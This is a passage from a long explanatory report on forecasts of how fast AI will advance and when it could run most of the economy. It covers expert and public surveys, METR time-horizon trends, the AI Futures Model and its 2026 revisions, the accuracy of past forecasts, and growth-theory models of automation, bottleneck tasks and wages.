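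The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the general approach, saying that they want to reward accuracy and that they trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one expert's. They also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. He proposes asking people directly what they believe and adding a separate question that can be scored.

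The AGI question avoids part of the problem because it asks for a probability rather than a share of votes. It still mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel, which tends to make high probabilities too low. For example, a forecaster might be 90 percent sure that AGI will exist before 2100. If they expect a majority of the panel to acknowledge AGI 85 percent of the time when it exists, and to announce it wrongly 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, they should answer 79 percent. The panel's dates may also be too late as forecasts of the technology, since experts could argue for years over whether a system qualifies. Scoring also helps less here, because LEAP is due to run for three years and someone would have to convene a new panel to settle a question about 2050 or 2065.

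### Growth and work if AI advances quickly

The surveys described so far concern what machines will be able to do. Karger and colleagues also asked how those capabilities would affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and respondents had to explain their answers.

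Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios describing what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
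- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents. Robots can assist in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, giving the slow scenario 45 percent and the rapid one 13 percent. The public gave the rapid scenario 18 percent.

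These probabilities have a weakness similar to LEAP's, since respondents predicted which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match. A commenter on titotal's post raised another objection to LEAP's scenarios, which closely resemble the ones in this study. Even the slow scenario is demanding, and offering it as the lowest option may lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. The economists' 61 percent for moderate or rapid progress could be too high for this reason. The objection applies less to the forecasts of what would happen *if* a scenario came true, which are the most useful part of the study.

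Karger and colleagues asked for annual GDP growth in the late 2040s, first with everything taken into account and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario had come true by 2030:

| Group | Growth, everything considered | Growth after rapid progress | Low and high forecasts after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
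| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The last column gives the median answers for the 10th and 90th percentiles of the growth rate.

If growth ran at 3.5 percent for 25 years instead of 2.5 percent, the economy would end up about 27 percent larger. At the AI experts' 5.3 percent, it would be almost twice as large. Still, the economists' figure has precedents in the decades after the Second World War, when the economy was not autonomous. Growth theory deals with why AI that surpasses people at most tasks might raise growth by so little.

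Taking all possibilities into account, the median respondent in each group expects labor force participation to decline only slightly, about as much as population aging alone would cause. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect participation to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

Economists expect that 55 percent of adults will still be in the labor force 20 years after AI has surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. This is the strongest survey evidence against an early autonomous economy, because the forecast already assumes that the technology arrives early. U.S. participation was that low before large numbers of women entered paid work.

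There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the figure. First, participation does not measure how much of the work machines do. People could keep their jobs but work 15 hours a week, or supervise software that does nearly everything. The labor force also includes the unemployed, so if a fifth of it could not find work, 55 percent participation would mean that only 44 percent of adults had jobs. Second, even the rapid scenario stops short of full feasibility. In it, AI surpasses people at *most* tasks and robots *assist* in homes and factories, which leaves jobs that only people can do. Economists might have given a much lower figure for a world in which machines could do everything.

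The economists were also far from certain. In their explanations, they cited adoption lags, government responses, shortages of infrastructure and the slow effects of earlier technologies. But the range of outcomes they considered plausible was much wider after rapid progress than in their overall forecasts. The median economist thought there was a 10 percent chance of growth below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent.

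The study's design let Karger and colleagues estimate how much of the spread in long-run forecasts came from disagreement about whether AI will progress rapidly, and how much from disagreement about its economic effects. They found that disagreement about economic effects contributed more. An earlier paper by Cunningham had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ about whether very capable AI will arrive. The distinction affects whether news about AI capabilities can resolve the disagreement. If two economists both give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, but one thinks it would bring 2 percent growth and the other 7 percent, such news would not bring them together. If instead they agreed on the effects but gave rapid progress chances of 5 percent and 50 percent, a few more years of AI releases could settle the matter.

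If the finding is right, much of the public argument about AGI dates is irrelevant to investors in an autonomous economy. Even if experts reliably knew that AGI would arrive in 2030, most of their disagreement about 2050 would remain. Evidence about whether firms that already have capable AI reorganize, and whom they stop hiring, would narrow that disagreement more.

### Who answers, and how well they forecast

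Most people who receive these surveys don't complete them. Grace and colleagues got answers from 15 percent of the researchers they contacted. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147, or 3 percent, completed the survey, and the final sample was even smaller. Only two of the 69 economists came from the study's group of well-known names, such as Nobel prize winners. A low response rate is understandable for an eight-hour questionnaire, but the people who took part may be unusually interested in AI.

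A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. To limit this risk, Grace and her co-authors mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the topic. Grace reports that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher and expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, so a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Karger and colleagues found that their economists were younger and more often European than the group they had invited, but correcting for experience and location made little difference to the main results.

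*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the AI Futures Project's earlier forecasting exercise, which anyone could join, had a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. That is 17 years earlier than the researchers' date of 2047, partly because the question leaves out physical work. People who volunteer for an exercise run by a group known for predicting early dates for AI are also likely to share its outlook.

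Knowing a lot about AI does not make someone good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting and that experts in many fields forecast badly. Averaging the answers can cancel individual errors that point in different directions, but not an error that nearly everyone shares. AI researchers are also no better than anyone else at judging how hospitals, insurers and tax offices will respond to the technology.

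Superforecasters have the opposite strengths, but they earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled within a few years. No one has a comparable record on questions about 2050. Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose long-term dates deserve trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later.

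## What models built on AI's rate of progress predict

Forecasting models produce some of the earliest dates for very capable AI. A modeler picks a measurable trend, decides what level it must reach before AI can replace a worker, and calculates when it will reach that level. Outsiders can check the resulting date more easily than a survey answer, because anyone who doubts it can see which assumption to change. In November 2026, the team behind the best-known model expected AI that could replace an AI company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027. The model does not forecast when machines would do most of the work in the rest of the economy.

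### Extrapolating a trend

The first forecasts of this kind were based on computing power. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts how Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and predicted in 1988 that AI would match people by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train a brain, and got a median of 2050 for transformative AI. These dates span 40 years, probably because the forecasters disagreed more about how much computing power is enough than about how fast computers improve.

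Many recent forecasts use the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, records how long human experts take to complete software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Its 80 percent horizon is shorter because the system must succeed more often.

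The best 80 percent horizon reached three hours in April 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Suppose AI could replace a company's programmers once it can handle tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. The number of doublings needed is log₂(2,000 ÷ 3), or about 9.4. At four months each, they take a little over three years. Other thresholds and doubling times give other dates:

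| Task length that AI must handle | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | December 2029 | September 2032 |

All of these inputs are defensible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on the AI Futures Model, lowered his threshold from three years to one in April 2026 and assumed a doubling time of four months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's older estimate was seven months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a large share of AI companies' computing budgets.

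The forecast also depends on whether the doublings speed up. Kokotajlo expects them to, because AI that beats people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. In December 2025, his date for fully automated coding was five years later, in 2034, if he assumed steady doubling instead.

Errors in measuring the horizon make less difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at four months per doubling, that would shift the date by only about five months.

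A more serious problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI has hardly more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A growth rate measured partly over the easier range will overestimate how fast AI progresses to longer tasks.

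The extrapolation also goes far beyond the tasks METR has used. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more, so the results for the best systems are very noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

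METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but work that needs judgment lagged behind coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most desk jobs include both work that software can check and work that needs judgment, so forecasts based on the time horizon for checkable tasks probably give too early a date for replacing a whole worker.

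### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model starts from trends like these and adds the effect of AI on AI research. It has five milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI makes all of the company's human researchers unnecessary.
- **Superintelligent AI Researcher:** AI's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher.
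- **TED-AI:** AI at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The main inputs are the leading company's computing power and its human researchers. Together they produce better software, which makes the next AI system more capable. That system then speeds up research in two ways. It writes code faster, so the company can set up more experiments, although this helps less and less because every experiment uses scarce computing power. It is also better at choosing experiments and learning from the results, which the modelers call research taste, so the company makes more progress with the same computing power.

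But ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress. Suppose that after AI replaces the human researchers, it takes six months to double the speed of research for the first time. In the median case of December 2025, if only taste improved, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last, and five doublings would take about 45 months. If each took 30 percent less time than the last, as in the team's previous model, five would take about 17 months. Doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which speeds up research in both cases.

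The team admits that only some of the inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo and his AI Futures Project colleague Eli Lifland use the same model with different guesses. Lifland attributed their largest disagreement about how research speeds up after coding is automated to how quickly research taste improves. He thought the biggest factor outside the model in their disagreement about when coding will be automated was Kokotajlo's feeling that it was closer.

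### A year of revisions

The dates have moved a long way in both directions:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

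The December 2025 model gave a date roughly three to five years later than its predecessor's, more because of better modeling than new evidence. The old model had left out how software research gets harder as it advances, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI systems help researchers. In April the dates moved earlier because the time horizons of new systems stayed on the fast trend and Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

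In August, AI Futures Project added two more trends, revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and thought that an uplift of 20 would be enough for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. But nobody knows the current uplift. Starting from 1.04, the low end of a METR study, would give spring 2030, and starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff, would give autumn 2027.

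A reader objected that AI making programmers faster, however much faster, does not show that it could work without them. The reply on AI Futures Project's blog was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift shows how close it is to doing everything. That is reasonable unless the last parts of the job are harder to automate than the earlier ones, in which case uplift could pass 20 while every team still needs someone to decide what to build.

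Methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, the team abandoned those dates. The methods were less independent than they looked because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favored numbers that fit its existing views.

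The November revision depends mostly on METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points on a combined test index 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI. Since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of that happening by November.

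This is a lot to conclude from one estimate at one company. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable results. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. Simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Several assume no further speed-up from automation, but they too rely on recent trends and what Anthropic has disclosed. The team also could not establish why its model had been wrong.

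### Where other forecasters stand

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast. Epoch AI quotes his earlier view that AI was becoming impressive as fast as optimists expected but useful only as fast as skeptics expected. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, though mathematics is an unusually favorable case because a computer can check a proof.

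Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published that month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
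| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all of a company's researchers | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | AGI, by the site's criteria | Median of February 2033 | September 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | November 2026 |

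The first two rows assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and Erdil's event is probably the most demanding of the five. Even so, the forecasters do disagree. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil differ mainly over how much test scores show about progress toward human-level AI, and less over how fast the scores will rise. Another record score would therefore do little to resolve their disagreement.

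FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks how individuals have changed their dates for when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch applies this definition to everyone's forecasts but concedes that it is a stretch for some of them. Most people moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the superforecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

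The forecasters' dates moved together, which suggests they are reacting to the same few AI releases and to one another. If so, 15 similar dates are much weaker evidence than 15 independent ones. FutureSearch also notes that forecasters who can predict which way they will revise their date next should revise it now.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so this was an optimistic group. Their median forecasts of test scores were mostly close:

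| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

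They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But even with the correct figure, the high end of the growth rates that many respondents assumed would have given only about $19 billion.

Forecasts for 2026 were more often too slow than too fast. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters on the expert panel expected AI to reach the three-hour horizon at the end of 2026, eight months later than it did. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Most forecasters were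 right, however, that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

The AI Futures team has also graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. That is a good result for such an aggressive forecast, but it covers only the period before AI was supposed to take over the research, and the dates for superintelligence depend on what happens after that.

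A record of one or two years cannot show whether a method works over ten. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe the field as immature. Few forecasts have resolved, companies train their systems to do well on the available tests, and no independent group has validated the influential models. Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved toward earlier dates. The August episode is a reason to give such agreement less weight when the methods share forecasters or data.

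RAND recommends using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures and choosing in advance which events would trigger a change of plan. Its examples are AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. An investor could use the same triggers, although they cover only software and AI research.

### From automated research to an automated economy

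One extrapolation does cover the whole economy. In December 2025 the AI Futures team noted that leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and that at this rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of world GDP, around the end of 2031. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion a year. From there, revenue would reach $100 trillion in mid-2031 at the same growth rate, in 2036 if it doubled every year, and in 2043 if it grew 50 percent a year. The team points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. Revenue could also understate automation if competition drives down AI prices.

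The other forecasts predict only when AI will reach a given capability. To estimate from them when an economy run by machines might arrive, an investor first has to allow for a deliberate slowdown, because the AI Futures forecasts have assumed since August that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The model tracks how well AI does software research, and the team says it converts this into general ability only "very roughly". An excellent AI researcher may still be poor at other desk work, such as negotiating a lease or calming an angry client, and the METR results on judgment suggest that such skills could lag. A fully autonomous economy would also need enough chips and electricity to run AI workers for millions of firms, at a price below the wages they replace.

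Physical work needs robots, and factories to build them. The model leaves out the automation of hardware production and of the wider economy, although Lifland adjusts his own forecasts for both. Finally, firms have to adopt the systems, which has taken decades with some earlier technologies. Any tasks that machines cannot do may also hold back the work that depends on those tasks.

A hypothetical example shows how much these additions matter. Suppose an investor starts with a 50 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 without a slowdown, the middle of the team's range. If she sees a 70 percent chance of no slowdown, and thinks a slowdown would rule out TED-AI before 2028, the overall chance falls to 35 percent. If she also gives machines a 30 percent chance of doing most of the world's work within ten years of TED-AI, the chance of an autonomous economy by the end of 2037 through this route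 is about 10 percent. If she raises the 30 percent estimate to 80 percent, the result is 28 percent. The chance that TED-AI arrives in 2028 or later would add something to both figures.

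## What growth theory says about the last tasks to be automated

In economists' growth models, a few tasks that people still do can hold back the whole economy and keep most of its income going to workers, even after machines have taken over the other tasks. That can change when machines take over the last essential task, and growth may then accelerate dramatically. Depending on the assumptions, this happens before 2060, after 2100 or never.

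### An economy as a list of tasks

To build a house, a firm has to draw plans, get permits, pour a foundation and install wiring. A person or a machine can do each task, and the firm switches to the machine once it is cheaper. How much the switch raises output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is very high, extra plans can replace a missing foundation, but if it is zero, they add nothing and the scarcest task limits output. Below 1, every task is essential, so a limited supply of any one task keeps output finite even when the supply of all the others is unlimited.

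For equally important tasks with inputs X, the usual formula for output Y at elasticity σ is:

Y = (average of X^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents equal −1, so output is the harmonic mean of the inputs, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/X.

Suppose an economy has ten tasks and 100 workers, ten on each task. Output is 1 divided by the average of 1/X across the tasks, where X is the amount of each task done. Each worker does one unit of work, so every task gets 10 units and output is 10. Machines then supply unlimited amounts of nine tasks, and 1/X for those tasks drops to zero. The tenth task still has ten workers, so its 1/X is 1/10. The average over all ten tasks is now 1/100, and output is 100, ten times the old level. Better machines for the nine tasks can't raise it further. But if the 90 displaced workers can all switch to the tenth task, that task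 gets 100 units. The average falls to 1/1,000 and output rises to 1,000, or 100 times the original level.

The result is very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Rise in output if workers stay put | Rise in output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 215 times | 2,150 times |

Most estimates of the elasticity are for capital and labor as a whole, not for individual tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3, the average in one review of the evidence, and argue that the elasticity for tasks should be no higher than that for capital and labor. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. The choice of elasticity explains much of the disagreement between economists who expect modest growth and those who expect explosive growth.

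### Who earns the income

Scarce tasks command high prices. At an elasticity of 0.5, each task's share of total income is its own 1/X divided by the sum of 1/X for all tasks. In the ten-task economy, with ten workers on the last task and machines on the other nine, the shares change as the machines improve:

| Machine input on each of nine tasks | Output compared with the start | Income paid for the human task |
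|---|---|---|
| Same as the workers it replaced | 1 times | 10% |
| 10 times as much | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times as much | 9.2 times | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100% |

Machines do nine out of ten tasks in every row, yet their share of income falls from 90 percent to nothing. An economy can therefore have almost all of its tasks automated while most of its income goes to people. In this example, that income goes to only ten people, because the 90 displaced workers cannot move into the remaining job.

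A milder version of this pattern appears in American data. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of private business tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975 and 81 percent in 2023. Over the whole period, capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Computers became far more powerful, but their share of income fell from about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3 percent.

Those counts are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one by a given year, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". The list also includes only tasks that existed throughout the period. New work such as repairing computers doesn't count as a new task, although much of today's employment is work that nobody did in 1950.

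### What partial automation is worth

In the same model, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited machine output in tasks that now receive a share s of GDP would multiply total output by 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to all cognitive work, which they assume receives a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited machine output of cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. At 0.5, GDP would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

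These figures exclude the other work that people replaced by machines could do. If the freed cognitive workers could increase the input to every other task by half, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be nearly 80 percent. That assumption is optimistic, since few accountants could quickly learn to wire houses, but over 20 years many displaced workers would surely do something useful.

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much smaller gains in the near term. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes his method, which combines estimates of which tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on each. For example, if AI cut costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, output would rise by about 0.75 percent. According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, or 0.7 percent over a decade. Aghion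 and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year, ten times as much.

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate was low because he judged most of the affected tasks to be low in value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. AI has since become reliable at much longer software tasks, which weakens the second reason. His estimate also covers realistic adoption over about ten years, so it doesn't apply to an economy in which machines can do nearly everything.

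### When machines can do the last task

As long as one essential task needs people, extra machines eventually add almost nothing to output. Once machines can do that task too, the economy can produce more of every input it needs. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $40 of output a year after repair costs, and their owners spend half of that on more machines. The stock of machines and output then both grow by 20 percent a year, without more workers. If research makes the machines twice as productive, growth rises to 40 percent.

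Erdil and Besiroglu calculated what it would take for output to grow by 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth. In a country that saves a fifth of its output, an AI system able to replace an average worker would have to cost no more than about $15,000. They estimated that such a system would cost $15,000 at 2023 chip prices, but they had to guess how much computing a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. Chip prices were halving every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold gap would close in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

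They also considered research, where ideas get harder to find, so doubling the effort raises productivity by only about 25 percent in the long run. But if doubling all the machines also raises output directly by more than about 60 percent, the two effects together more than double output, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. That 60 percent threshold is fairly low, since a country that duplicated all its factories, vehicles and workers would probably produce about twice as much.

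Fast growth may come late even if automation is steady. In the ten-task example where workers can move between tasks, halving the human share of tasks always multiplies output by four. If machines take over 1 percent of all tasks each year and can do unlimited amounts of them, growth averages about 2 percent a year over the first decade. It averages 15 percent a year while the human share falls from 20 to 10 percent, and 32 percent a year while the share falls from 10 to 5 percent. Slow growth in the early decades is therefore weak evidence that automation has stalled.

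### Wages after full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can already do every kind of work, given enough computing power. It distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, which doesn't. In the model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

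Workers in this economy still earn wages, but never more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. If the computing needed to do an accountant's work costs $30,000 a year, no client has a reason to pay a human accountant more than that. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AI could do everything. But wages stop growing while output continues to grow with the supply of computing power, so workers' share of income falls toward zero.

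This looks like the opposite of the ten-task example, where people's share of income approached 100 percent because no machine could do the tenth task at any price. Once a machine can do that task, even at great expense, its cost caps wages. For an owner of capital, the arrival of the first machine that can do the last human job, even an expensive one, may therefore matter more than its widespread use.

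Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, is more pessimistic about wages. Karger and colleagues report that in one of his models, productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. Restrepo assumes that the amount of computing needed to copy a worker eventually stops falling. If it didn't, the ceiling on wages could keep falling too.

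In both cases, the income shift can happen while people still have jobs. In Restrepo's economy, people may keep working as potters, waiters and judges indefinitely, so it might never be fully autonomous by the strictest definition.

### How Jones and his critics date the explosion

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in earlier work that bottlenecks could keep growth modest even when machines do nearly all tasks, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. They left the timing open. Charles Jones and Tonetti have since fitted a similar model to American data and run it forward at two speeds.

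In the slow version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2 percent and nears 10 percent by 2040. If machines can do every task, income becomes infinite before 2060, which is impossible, so growth would run into some limit outside the model. In an updated version that Jones presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

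What happens after that depends on the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti work out three possibilities:

- **Machines can eventually do everything.** Growth explodes and capital receives all the income.
- **People always keep 3 percent of tasks.** These might include comforting a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at such work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year, and capital's share of income falls to zero.
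- **The human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never gets there.** Capital's share settles at about 37 percent. Machines do almost everything, yet workers still receive most of the income.

The slow version has a serious weakness in its reliance on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines take over tasks. If they did so only half as fast, their minimum advantage over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the whole forecast would change. The fast version starts from a growth rate that the economy has not reached on average. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) quotes Korinek as saying in September 2026 that "you can't really see AI anywhere yet" in the broad economic figures.

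Jones's main historical argument is that electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all failed to raise American growth per person above its average of about 2 percent a year. As Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) puts it, those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those technologies could replace workers in general. People are the one major input that an economy can't increase by investing more, and AI may remove that limit. The reply is convincing for AI that can do nearly all work, but it has little bearing on AI that leaves important tasks to people.

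Others object to Jones's timing. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the two camps' disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks, and notes that in the slow forecast an explosion might not become visible until after 2100. Bayesian Investor expects automation earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

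Erdil and Besiroglu argue that even a lasting bottleneck could permit explosive growth for a while. If people keep 10 percent of tasks and can move into them, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 allows output to rise a hundredfold. That is growth of 26 percent a year if the rise takes 20 years, but only 6 percent if it takes 80. Overall, they consider explosive growth by 2100 about as likely as not, provided that AI can do nearly all work. Their paper's introduction omits this condition, which matters because an investor who gives near-complete automation a 60 percent chance by 2100 would put the chance of explosive growth at only about 30 percent.

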